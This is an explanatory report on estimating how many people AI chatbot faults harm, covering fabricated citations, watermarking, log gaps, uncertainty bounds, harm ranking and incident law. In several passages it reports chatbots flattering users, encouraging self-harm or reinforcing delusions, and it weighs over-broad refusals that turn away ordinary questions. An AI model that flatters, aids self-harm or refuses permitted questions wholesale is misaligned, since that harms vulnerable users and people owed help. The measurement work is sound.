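A researcher who can obtain the documents doesn't have to wait for someone to complain. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against large databases of publications. Some real references never match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers used the period before chatbots became common as a baseline:

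fake references = (share unmatched now − share unmatched before) × number of references

The researchers estimated that four collections of papers would contain 146,932 fake references in 2025, using data through August and assuming the trend would continue. Other changes in how people write papers could explain some of the excess, but it was larger in papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, which supports attributing it to AI.

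They also followed 2,241 biology preprints, papers posted before peer review, to their published versions. Of the fake references in the preprints, 85.3 percent remained in the published versions. A developer's logs could show how many references its model invented, but not how many of those references authors kept or journals printed.

The same method would work on court filings if researchers could get a random sample of them. It would find only citations to cases that don't exist, not real cases that a model had misdescribed.

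### Watermarks, metadata and hashes

When someone copies a chatbot's text into a document, the request ID normally doesn't go with it. A *watermark* is a hidden pattern in the output itself, so it gets copied along with the text. In a simple text watermark, a secret key divides the possible next words into two equal groups at every step, and the model slightly favors one group. Ordinary text uses the favored group about half the time, while watermarked text might use it 70 percent of the time, for example.

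| What someone posts | Words | Words from the favored group | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole reply | 200 | 140 | Less than 1 in 10 million |
| The reply with half its words replaced | 200 | 120 | About 1 in 350 |
| A short extract | 30 | 21 | About 1 in 50 |

An investigator who searched a million ordinary web pages for matches as weak as the middle row would get nearly 3,000 false ones.

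SynthID, Google's watermark, uses a more elaborate version of this idea for text and hides a pattern in the pixels of images. The text watermark can survive light editing, but translation or thorough rewriting can remove most of it. It is also weaker in short factual answers, because a model can't vary a drug's name or dose to fit the pattern. The image watermark is designed to survive cropping and compression, but determined editing may still remove it. Even a perfect match would normally show only that a Google system made the output, not which conversation it came from.

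C2PA, an industry standard, instead attaches a signed record to a file that can state which tool made the file and how people edited it. This record can be more specific than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and many websites remove it from uploaded images. A missing record is therefore not evidence that a person made the image.

A developer can also save a *content hash*, a short code calculated from each output. If an exact copy turns up later, its hash will match, even if the developer has deleted the original text. But changing one comma produces a completely different hash. For images, developers can use "perceptual" hashes, which still match after resizing and small changes but sometimes match two different pictures.

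Without any of these marks, an investigator has to guess from the style of the writing, which can be unreliable. In Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, a detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 percent of one set of legal complaints from Santa Clara, California, as AI-written, depending on its settings. Calibrating detectors on filings from Charlotin's database and on filings written before ChatGPT gave a steadier estimate of more than a third. But a style detector can't reliably identify which developer's model wrote a text, and it can't determine whether the text is wrong.

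### Counting copies, views and readers

Publishing a reply can expose thousands of people to it, when a private reply usually has one reader. Suppose the pharmacy chain's app receives 25 wrong replies about the painkiller's dose, and an employee pastes one into a help page. The page gets 40,000 views from 30,000 people. Three other websites copy it and get another 12,000 views in total.

The developer's log still contains 25 wrong replies, but four public copies now have 52,000 views in total. The number of readers can only be given as a range, 30,000 to 42,000, because nobody knows how many people saw more than one copy or returned to the same one. Excluding automated visits could lower the figures for both views and readers. An investigator should report outputs, copies, views and readers separately. The January estimates of Grok's images, for example, counted posts and not the people who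 saw them.

Published copies also have their own exposure windows. The help page keeps misleading people after the faulty model is withdrawn, until the pharmacy corrects it.

Often nobody can trace a published copy back to its source. Techdirt lists five nonexistent Electronic Frontier Foundation employees whom one news site quoted as experts within two months. An AI model probably invented them, but nobody can tell from the articles which one. The site could count its readers, but the model's developer would have no reason to look there.

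For API customers, the developer can at least send a notice with the dates of the fault and the affected request IDs, then ask what happened to each reply. Suppose 50 businesses received 2,000 wrong replies. Thirty of them, which received 1,400 of the replies, answer that 1,100 reached a user. Anywhere from none to all of the other 600 may have reached a user, so the total is between 1,100 and 1,700. Applying the rate from the 30 businesses that answered to the other 20 would give a total of about 1,570, but that could be too low, because businesses with records good enough to answer may also have caught more mistakes.

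The notice should also ask whether anyone published or reused a reply. Otherwise, the pharmacy would report its help page as a single case. The developer has no contract with the three websites that copied the page, so it would have to search for the wording and ask each site to correct the text and share its view count.

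## Combining partial counts into one published figure

The developer in the painkiller example has readable logs for some conversations, bare request counts for others and nothing from the people who were misled. To publish one figure for the number of people who got a wrong dose, it has to combine measurements with assumptions. Suppose its investigator doesn't know the true totals given earlier and has only these inputs:

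| Input | Best estimate | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable conversations about the dose | 84,000 | Exact | Search of the logs |
| Readable conversations with a wrong reply | 5,560 | 4,980 to 6,140 | Pharmacists' readings |
| Unreadable conversations about the dose | 36,000 | 30,000 to 42,000 | Request counts |
| Failure rate in unreadable conversations, relative to readable ones | 1 | 0.5 to 2 | Assumption |
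| Wrong conversations per person misled | 1.07 | 1.00 to 1.14 | Linked accounts in the readable logs |

The second row combines estimates from flagged and unflagged conversations. A classifier flagged 8,000 of the 84,000 readable conversations. Pharmacists read 500 of the flagged conversations and found 300 wrong, which scales up to 4,800. They also read 1,000 of the 76,000 unflagged conversations and found 10 wrong, which scales up to 760. The estimated total is 5,560, or 6.6 percent of the readable conversations.

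The number of people misled is then:

people = (wrong readable conversations + unreadable conversations × readable failure rate × relative rate) / wrong conversations per person

The best estimates give (5,560 + 2,380) / 1.07, or about 7,400 people.

### Finding the range by simulation

To get a range, a computer draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the number of people, and repeats this 100,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the results run from about 6,000 to 10,000. Setting every input to its most extreme value at once would give 5,100 to 12,300, which is too wide because the inputs are unlikely to all be extreme in the same direction.

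The investigator can express uncertainty about the relative rate with a method from Mengesha and colleagues, who give each uncertain quantity an uncertainty factor *u*. The 95 percent range runs from the best estimate divided by *u* to the best estimate multiplied by *u*. If the best estimate is that unreadable and readable conversations have the same failure rate, a *u* of 2 means the unreadable rate is as likely to be less than half the readable rate as more than double it.

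Running the simulation again with one input fixed at its best estimate shows how much that input matters.

| Input treated as certain | 95% range for people misled |
|---|---|
| None | 6,000 to 10,000 |
| Wrong readable conversations | 6,200 to 9,800 |
| Number of unreadable conversations | 6,000 to 9,900 |
| Wrong conversations per person | 6,100 to 9,900 |
| Relative rate in unreadable conversations | 6,500 to 8,500 |

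Having the pharmacists read all 84,000 conversations would barely narrow the range. Almost half of its width comes from the one input that nobody measured. If some customers with unreadable traffic checked their own logs, and their results reduced the uncertainty factor from 2 to 1.3, the range would shrink to about 6,400 to 8,700.

When one error would affect several inputs, the simulation should not draw those inputs independently. If the pharmacists were too strict, for example, the failure rate would be too high for both kinds of conversation, so the simulation should draw that rate once and use it for both. Mengesha and colleagues drew their quantities independently when they simulated the change in how US chatbots handled conversations about suicide and self-harm. Their best estimates had the failure rate falling while use grew, and 58.6 percent of simulated results agreed. Another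 9.8 percent had the failure rate rising without a fall in use, and most of the rest were inconclusive. But all their estimates relied on the same OpenAI figure for the share of users who have such conversations, and an error in that figure would largely cancel out when comparing years. Their simulation may therefore overstate the uncertainty about the trend.

### What the unreadable traffic could hide

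A skeptic could reject the assumption that the unreadable conversations failed between half and twice as often as the rest. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recommends starting with no assumption about missing data at all. The failure rate among the missing conversations must be between 0 and 100 percent, so:

observed rate × share observed ≤ overall rate ≤ observed rate × share observed + share missing

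Here 30 percent of the conversations are unreadable. The overall rate is therefore at least 0.7 × 6.6 percent, or 4.6 percent (about 5,600 conversations), and at most 30 percentage points more, or 34.6 percent (about 41,600). The gap between these limits always equals the missing share, so reading more of the available logs cannot narrow it.

Bounds this wide have long put researchers off. Manski recounts that three statisticians proposed a similarly cautious treatment of survey nonresponse in 1954, and that one of them, William Cochran, later judged the results too wide to be useful. The usual alternative is to assume that data are "missing at random", meaning that the missing conversations failed as often as the observed ones. That gives a single figure, 6.6 percent, but Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal experiment. Between these extremes, stronger assumptions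 give narrower ranges:

| Assumption about unreadable conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% to 34.6% |
| They failed at most three times as often | 4.6% to 10.6% |
| They failed between half and twice as often | 5.6% to 8.6% |
| They failed equally often | 6.6% |

These ranges don't include sampling error. Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" is that conclusions become less credible as their assumptions get stronger, so the investigator should publish the first row along with whichever row they prefer.

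Investigators can defend the third row with evidence from similar customers. If failure rates ran from 3.5 to 12 percent among business customers whose logs the developer can read, a range of half to double the average would cover all of them. Investigators could also replay test questions through the faulty version with the system prompts of customers who agree to share them. Neither check would be conclusive, because a hospital with a zero-retention contract may differ from every customer whose logs were kept.

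Comparing groups can also narrow the range. Suppose the developer released the same update in two regions. In one, 10 percent of conversations are missing and 6 percent of the rest failed, so the true rate is between 5.4 and 15.4 percent. In the other, half are missing and 14 percent of the rest failed, so the true rate is between 7 and 57 percent. If the true rate was the same in both regions, it must be between 7 and 15.4 percent, with the lower limit coming from the region with worse records. To justify assuming equal rates, the investigator would have to argue that people in both regions asked similar questions in similar languages.

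### The excess over the previous version

Some of those 7,400 people would have got a wrong dose from the previous version too. In the paired replay described earlier, the update accounted for 40 percent of the wrong replies, with a 95 percent interval of about 27 to 51 percent. Adding that share to the simulation gives an estimate that about 3,000 more people got a wrong dose than would have with the previous version, with a range of 2,000 to 4,300. This assumes that the share is the same for people as for replies, and the same for unreadable traffic as for readable traffic.

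The excess is the better measure of the incident's size, because it counts only what the update added. But the developer should warn all 7,400 people, because a wrong dose from an old fault is just as dangerous. Publishing only the excess would also make a developer with a bad previous version look better.

### What the model caused

Replaying a conversation gives a baseline for an error such as a wrong dose, but not for an outcome such as a suicidal crisis, because nobody can rerun a person's month with a different chatbot.

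Suppose one in 10,000 people has such a crisis in an ordinary week. Among the 10 million people who used the faulty version, about 1,000 would have had one anyway. If the fault caused another 100, the developer might count 1,100 users in crisis but couldn't tell which 100 were due to the fault. OpenAI's estimates of users in distress have the same limitation. People who are already unwell may also turn to a chatbot for help, so use and distress would be correlated even if the chatbot did no harm.

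*The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) compares relying on a platform's own data to studying smoking only among people who buy cigarettes. A developer's logs don't include people who didn't use the product, but they can include people who used a different version, which allows some comparisons.

#### Staggered rollouts

If a developer gives an update to a random half of its users a week before the rest, any difference between the two groups should come from the update or from chance. The developer can use the assignment records from a past rollout like this to study a harmful behavior, without planning an experiment on it.

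Each group would need about 16 million users to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 11 crises per 100,000 people. The developer also has to measure crises the same way in both groups, preferably outside the chat. If a warmer version makes people more willing to confide in it, the logs will contain more distress even if the users are no worse off.

Outsiders can sometimes use a rollout that a company staggered for its own reasons. The American Economic Association's *Social media and depression* (2022) describes how Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's early spread across US colleges. Students at colleges that had Facebook reported feeling hopeless almost 0.1 standard deviations more often, and the effects were worse for students exposed longer. Facebook did not choose the colleges at random, so this kind of comparison depends on assuming that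 mental health at the early and late colleges would otherwise have followed the same trend.

#### Before-and-after comparisons

Comparing the periods before and after an update is easier but gives much weaker evidence. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project. Among the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm, most placed it between April and September 2025. That timing fits the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but OpenAI also gave ChatGPT memory across chats that month, and the researchers note that growing use alone could explain the pattern.

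A search of patient records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center has a similar problem. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* identified 28 patients with what its raters judged to be AI psychosis, most of them documented after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. But more than half of the search period fell after that release, and many more people were using chatbots by then. A comparison group that kept the old version throughout would help separate the update's effect from these trends.

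#### Health records

Medical records can capture harm that never appears in a chat. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for words such as "ChatGPT" and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks there are many more cases, because staff have to know about a patient's chatbot use and write it down. Such notes have become more common, which he attributes partly to growing awareness among staff. The researchers say the study doesn't establish a causal link.

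These 38 patients are about 0.07 percent of the total, which matches OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because the first figure measures apparent harm among psychiatric patients and the second measures signs of illness among all users.

A stronger study would, with users' consent, link records of which version each person received, and when, to hospital admissions. Parikh and colleagues sketch a related design for depression. Researchers would recruit people aged 13 to 17 with no previous diagnosis, track their chatbot use for 12 months through surveys and app logs, and record who develops depression. They would adjust for earlier mental health, family income and social media use. Even then, the chatbot would probably change during the study.

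### Capture–recapture

When investigators have only lists of known cases, they can try to estimate the unknown ones from how much the lists overlap. Ecologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. Suppose users reported 200 cases to the developer, journalists found 150, and 30 cases appear on both lists. The developer's list therefore contains 30 of the journalists' 150 cases, or 20 percent. If it contains 20 percent of all cases, there are 200 / 0.2, or 1,000:

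total = first list × second list / overlap = 200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000

The lists contain 320 different cases, so 680 would be unknown. Chapman's formula, which *Hepatitis A surveillance* uses to reduce bias in small samples, gives a total of 978, with a 95 percent interval of 700 to 1,256.

That interval holds only if a case's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Reports about AI break this assumption in several ways:

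- **Referrals.** A person who complains to the developer may also contact a journalist. If 15 of the 30 shared cases reached the journalists only in this way, the independent overlap is 15 in a list of 135, and the estimate becomes 1,800.
- **Different kinds of cases.** Someone in the grip of a delusion is unlikely to report it, but a relative might. In the study by Morrin and colleagues, loss of insight was 38 percentage points more common in reports from relatives and others than in reports from the people affected. Two lists drawn from these different sources would overlap too little, and the estimate would be too high.
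- **Missed matches.** The Human Line Project removed identifying details before sharing its reports, which protects people but makes it hard to match them with another list. If the true overlap were 40 and the investigator recognized only 30, the correct estimate would be 750.
- **Cases nobody can report.** A user who never learns that a dose was wrong has almost no chance of appearing on either list, so the method can't count them.

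A third list helps test for such links, but the total may still be uncertain. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, studied lists of problem drug users in England from treatment, arrest and probation records. Officials often refer people between these services. The lists named 192,551 people. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly but gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000.

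*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) explains that every such estimate needs an untestable assumption about the people missing from all the lists. Researchers who can't justify that assumption should not publish a total. For most collections of AI complaints and news stories, that would mean publishing the 320 distinct cases as a minimum and leaving out the estimated total of 1,000. The method is much safer if one of the lists is a random sample of the logs, because its selection doesn't depend on who complained.

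### What to publish

Besides the definition, unit, population, period, method and uncertainty that any estimate needs, a combined figure should come with:

- every input, marked as measured or assumed
- the share of traffic that nobody could read, with the worst-case bounds
- both the total and the excess over the previous version
- the input that contributes most to the width of the range
- a version number, with the reason for each revision

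Sometimes a report should say that no estimate is possible. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard incident report that would help with some of this. A shared ID links the initial, follow-up and final reports, and the reporter marks dates and numbers of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. Affected people who never used the system are counted separately from users, a category that would cover someone misled by a copied help page. However, the template has fields for a number and "additional detail", so the range and the method would have to go in the free text. It also defines an incident's end as the date the system returned to normal, though a copied page can keep misleading people after that.

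Linked reports make it easier to revise a figure openly. Suppose the pharmacists decide to excuse wrong replies that also told the user to check the packet, and new evidence then arrives from business customers:

| Version | Definition | Evidence | People misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | Original | 7,400 |
| 2 | Narrower | Original | 4,400 |
| 3 | Narrower | With customers' records | 5,200 |

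The new evidence raised the estimate by 18 percent, but the change of definition hid the increase. Someone who saw only the first and last versions would conclude that the incident was 30 percent smaller than the developer had thought. The developer can prevent this by applying the new definition to the old sample and publishing the result before adding new evidence.

Outsiders also need a way to check the inputs. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler, who warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymized records of harm, including borderline cases, with independent researchers and health authorities, and to publish safety results whatever they show.

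Outside audits are another option, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that public accounts of existing audits are inconsistent and often include little detail about method. For the painkiller estimate, an auditor could have other pharmacists relabel a few hundred of the sampled conversations, check the exposure dates against the release records, and rerun the simulation with a different assumption about the unreadable traffic. The developer would have to show the auditor private conversations, but only a small sample.

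## Ranking behaviors when harm is rare but concentrated

Once a developer has estimated how many people each fault misled, it has to decide which fault to fix first, and regulators have to decide which to investigate. Both also need to consider how severe the harm was, because one fault may give thousands of people an upset stomach while another puts twenty in the hospital.

### "Extremely rare" and 560,000 people

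The best-known argument of this kind began in October 2025, when OpenAI called the mental-health conversations that raise safety concerns "extremely rare". Critics replied that its estimate for possible psychosis or mania, 0.07 percent of 800 million weekly users, came to 560,000 people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would now be at least 630,000 people.

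The percentage is useful for planning a sample and for comparing products or periods of different sizes, but it doesn't show whether the problem is small. The word "rare" also needs a defined scale. On European drug labels, a "rare" side effect occurs in 1 to 10 of every 10,000 patients, and a "very rare" one in fewer than 1. By that convention, 0.07 percent is rare, and the 0.15 percent of users who showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent would be "uncommon", the next category up.

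The head count is useful for judging how much is at stake if ChatGPT answers such people badly, but it covers a single week. The total for a year could range from 560,000, if the same people showed these signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week.

Neither figure is the number of people ChatGPT harmed. If it answered 1 percent of the 560,000 people badly, that would be 5,600 people, and 20 percent would be 112,000. We also can't tell from either figure whether the bad replies were spread evenly across users or went repeatedly to the same few.

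A company can report both how often a harm occurs and how many people it affects. Anthropic wrote that severe disempowerment potential occurs "very rarely" in Claude conversations, but that even a very low rate affects a substantial number of people.

### Three ways to rank

Suppose a developer finds two faults in a model. In one, the model tells people to take a common supplement on an empty stomach, which makes some of them sick for a day. In the other, it encourages people on medication for psychosis to stop taking it, and some of them relapse and go to the hospital.

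| | Nausea fault | Relapse fault |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 10,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Share who get the bad advice | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those who come to harm | 20% | 10% |
| People harmed | 20,000 | 20 |
| Days of health each one loses | 1 | 1,000 |
| Total days lost | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The last row is the *expected harm*:

expected harm = exposure × rate × chance of harm × severity

An argument for ranking by expected harm is that it counts everyone affected, including twenty thousand people who each suffer the real harm of losing a day. A developer that looks only at its worst cases may never fix a fault that makes millions of people slightly worse off. To use the formula, the developer also has to state its assumptions, so outsiders can dispute individual ones.

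Here the two faults tie, but the tie depends on the weakest inputs. The relapse fault would rank first if a relapse counted as 2,000 days rather than 1,000, and the nausea fault would rank first if it counted as 500. The estimate for the relapse fault is also less certain, because it is based on 20 people and a guess about how many would have relapsed anyway.

Another approach gives priority to the people who lose the most. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician at a television station who is receiving painful electric shocks and can't be rescued without interrupting a World Cup match. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable. Adding up everyone's losses can't explain that judgment, since with enough viewers their combined loss would be greater than his.

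A developer can apply a moderate version of this idea by giving larger losses extra weight, for example by raising each person's loss to the power of 1.2. The nausea fault still scores 20,000, but the relapse fault now scores about 80,000, so the nausea fault would have to harm about four times as many people to score the same. Nobody can prove that 1.2 is the right power, so the developer should publish the ranking at several values.

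Priority can also go to people who were already badly off. Someone in a mental-health crisis may be less able to recognize bad advice and may have nobody else to ask. People who were already badly off are usually also the ones harmed most, but not always. A healthy person who loses a kidney to a wrong dose is badly harmed but was not vulnerable beforehand.

A threshold rule treats one sufficiently severe case, such as a death or a hospital admission, as enough to require action, without any calculation. Its great advantage is that it works when nobody has good numbers. In the first days of an incident, the logs may be missing and the rate unknown, but a single verified case proves that the model can cause the harm. More people could be hurt, some of them permanently, if action waits for a reliable rate.

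| Rule | Nausea fault | Relapse fault | Which ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people harmed | 20,000 | 20 | Nausea |
| Expected harm | 20,000 days | 20,000 days | Tie |
| Extra weight for large losses | 20,000 | About 80,000 | Relapse |
| One hospital admission is enough | Not met | Met | Relapse |

A threshold can't rank two faults that both exceed it, so 20 relapses count the same as 2,000. And in a product with 900 million weekly users, an event that happens to one person in 10 million each week will happen to 90 of them, even if the chatbot has nothing to do with it. A threshold therefore has to require some evidence that the model contributed.

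A threshold is the best trigger for an urgent response, such as withdrawing a model or preserving logs. Ranking by expected harm is better for dividing engineers' time among the remaining faults. The ranking can give extra weight to large losses if the developer is willing to defend that weighting.

### Why severity–frequency matrices mislead

Many organizations rank risks with a matrix. They score frequency and severity from 1 to 5 each, then multiply the two scores. The result looks like expected harm, but the scores are *ordinal*, meaning they show only an order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

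Suppose each step up either scale represents a tenfold increase. A frequency of 1 means up to 10 people harmed, 2 means up to 100, and so on, up to 5, which means more than 10,000. A severity of 1 means up to one day of lost health, 2 means up to 10 days, and so on. The table adds a third fault, which gives 200 people a rash for 100 days.

| Fault | Total days lost | Frequency | Severity | Product | Sum |
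|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nausea | 20,000 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Rash | 20,000 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Relapse | 20,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

All three faults led to the same number of lost days, but multiplying the scores ranks the rash well above the nausea. Adding the scores correctly ranks all three equally here, because each step stands for a factor of ten, so adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent. On a typical scale of "minor, moderate, major", the steps have no fixed size, so neither the sum nor the product has a definite meaning.

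The categories also group together very different amounts of harm, so the matrix can rank a smaller harm above a larger one. A fault that makes 110 people lose 11 days each (1,210 days in total) scores 3 × 3, or 9, while one that makes 1,000 people lose 10 days each (10,000 days in total) scores 3 × 2, or 6.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described these problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and showed that a matrix can do worse than random guessing when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe. A developer comparing widespread annoyances with rare disasters is in that situation.

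People can also move a fault around the matrix without changing any facts. If the developer splits the relapse fault into four incidents, one for each language, and each harms five people, each incident's frequency score drops from 2 to 1. Its overall score is then 4 instead of 8, so the fault looks less urgent. If the frequency scale uses rates instead of counts, changing the denominator has the same effect.

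A matrix is still a quick way to sort a long list of faults, provided that a person reviews any death or serious injury, whatever its score. For the faults near the top, the developer should go back to the estimated number of people injured and the severity of their injuries.

### Where the risk is concentrated

Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that the share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential (a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions) varied widely by subject. An overall average can therefore differ greatly from the rate in a particular subject.

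| Subject | Moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Under 1% |

Anthropic's own chart of the results puts relationships and lifestyle at about 9.5 percent, so the 8 percent is approximate.

Software made up about 40 percent of conversations, which pulled the average down. An investigator would expect to find fewer than 40 cases in 4,000 conversations about software, compared with around 320 in the same number about relationships. If Claude's users began doing more programming, the overall rate would fall even though people asking about relationships would be no safer.

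Disempowerment potential and signs that the user had been affected both became more common as the user's vulnerability increased. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. In a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be roughly 300,000. Both also became more common as users' emotional attachment to Claude and dependence on it increased. Attachment was severe in about 1 in 1,200 conversations, and dependence in about 1 in 2,500.

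This is good evidence that the average understates the risk to some users, but the size of the difference is less certain. The same model rated both the user's vulnerability and the potential for distortion, so a distressed tone could have raised both ratings. The pattern also does not show that vulnerability caused the distortion, since a long conversation that validates someone's fears may make them more vulnerable.

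#### Users who developed delusions

Exposure can be highly concentrated in the logs of people who came to harm. Moore and colleagues studied 19 such people, who had 4,761 conversations with chatbots. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long conversations contained most of the messages. Language-model annotators judged that 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

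The researchers confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10 percent, which is only about seven cases. These all came from people selected because they reported harm.

Those 69 messages are about 0.02 percent of the 391,562 in the logs, while OpenAI estimated 0.05 percent for ChatGPT as a whole. The definitions differ, and the researchers' strict search probably missed some messages, but the comparison shows how a rate per message can make a group of people in serious trouble look safer than the general public. Heavy users also send many ordinary messages, which lower the share that are dangerous.

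Heavy use may also make the model less safe. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) had newer models write the next reply in 589 conversation histories from 18 such users. Adding 350 earlier messages to the history raised the rate at which the models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts from 30.0 to 41.1 percent. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. The two tests used different conversations and standards, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but an investigator should measure failure rates separately for long histories.

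#### The counts alleged in Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his family sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* gives message counts that it attributes to OpenAI's monitoring. These are allegations, and the filings described here include no court ruling on them.

| Alleged in the complaint | Count |
|---|---|
| Mentions of suicide by Adam | 213 |
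| Mentions of suicide by ChatGPT | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm | 377 |
| Flagged with over 50% confidence | 181 |
| Flagged with over 90% confidence | 23 |

The complaint also alleges that flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

OpenAI denies responsibility for a teenager's death by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company said ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that a full reading of his chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI added that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used ChatGPT. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), the company said that the original complaint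 quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context. It also argued that he had misused the product, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*.

The two sides' counts could both be accurate. A mention of suicide may be part of a message urging someone to get help, so the 1,275 mentions were not necessarily all in harmful replies. The 100 referrals to help don't show how good the other replies were. Someone would have to read the conversations to judge either claim.

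Whatever a court decides, the alleged counts illustrate a weakness in weekly user figures. Counting the users who have at least one flagged message each week treats a person with two such messages the same as a person with 20, so it would miss the alleged escalation.

The case and other suits over ChatGPT are now part of a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. The judge there approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

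### How to report concentration

A developer should publish the rate within at-risk groups alongside the overall rate. Suppose that, among a million conversations, it finds 1,000 that each contain one bad reply to a user in distress or asking about their health. A severely vulnerable person took part in 1 of every 300 conversations.

| | Conversations | With a bad reply | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
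| Severely vulnerable users | 3,333 | 200 | 6% |
| Everyone else | 996,667 | 800 | 0.08% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The vulnerable group's rate of bad replies is 6 percent, 75 times everyone else's, but four-fifths of the bad replies went to other people. Publishing both the group's rate and the overall rate of 0.1 percent would show the danger to the vulnerable group without hiding the other cases.

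A classifier has to find the vulnerable group, and its mistakes tend to make the group look safer. If it recognizes 90 percent of vulnerable users but wrongly includes 1 percent of everyone else, the group grows to about 13,000 conversations, most of them ordinary, and the measured rate drops from 6 percent to about 1.4 percent. People should therefore check whether a sample of the group's members belong in it, as well as checking the replies.

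The next thing to publish is how often the same person was exposed. If the developer can link conversations to accounts, it might find this:

| Bad replies received in the week | People | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 to 9 | 50 | 200 |
| 10 or more | 6 | 300 |

Affected people received an average of 1.8 bad replies each, but nine in ten received only one, while six people received 50 each. The developer most needs to contact those six, and a clinician should read their conversations first. Weekly counts for each of them would show whether their exposure was growing.

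Small groups create a privacy problem. A published row about six people with a particular illness in a particular country might identify one of them, so the public version may have to list the count as "fewer than 10" while a regulator or auditor sees the exact number. The developer still shouldn't leave the row out, even though a tool with a minimum group size would do so automatically.

A report should describe some of the worst cases alongside the averages, with permission where possible, and explain how reviewers chose them. For example, reviewers might explain that they chose the three most serious of 200 conversations that clinicians read. Without this explanation, readers can't tell whether the cases came from 200 conversations or 200 million.

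### Whether vivid cases distort priorities

Critics of this approach worry that a tragic story will pull resources away from larger but duller problems. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence of this in a 2007 experiment, in which people gave about twice as much to help one named girl as they did after reading statistics about millions of people in need. Journalists and lawyers also look for cases with a sympathetic victim and a clear record, so the best-known harms may not be typical.

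*DelusionEval* shows how selection can exaggerate how common a behavior is. Researchers chose the original conversations because they contained harmful replies, and 86.2 percent of the scored replies in them showed delusion-related behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3 percent, even though GPT-4o had written at least 64 percent of the originals. Much of the difference probably comes from choosing conversations that had gone badly. The right baseline for GPT-5.4's 15.6 percent is therefore 50.3 percent, which still suggests a large improvement.

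Safeguards prompted by a vivid case can also hurt people. Suppose the developer responds to the relapse fault by stopping the model from discussing any psychiatric medication, and this turns away a million people with ordinary questions. If one in 50 of them loses a day of health as a result, the safeguard causes the loss of 20,000 healthy days, as many as the fault did. A fix limited to users who ask about stopping their medication would affect about 2,000 people.

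A single case is poor evidence of how often a behavior occurs, but it can be good evidence of how severe the harm is and how the failure unfolds, which averages don't show. If the developer then finds few similar cases in a random sample, it can put less effort into that problem without having ignored it.

### What the law treats as decisive

Laws on AI incidents mostly rely on severity thresholds. The European Union's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), part of its AI Act, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident once they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. AI CERTs, a certification company, lists shorter limits of ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

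The European Union defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
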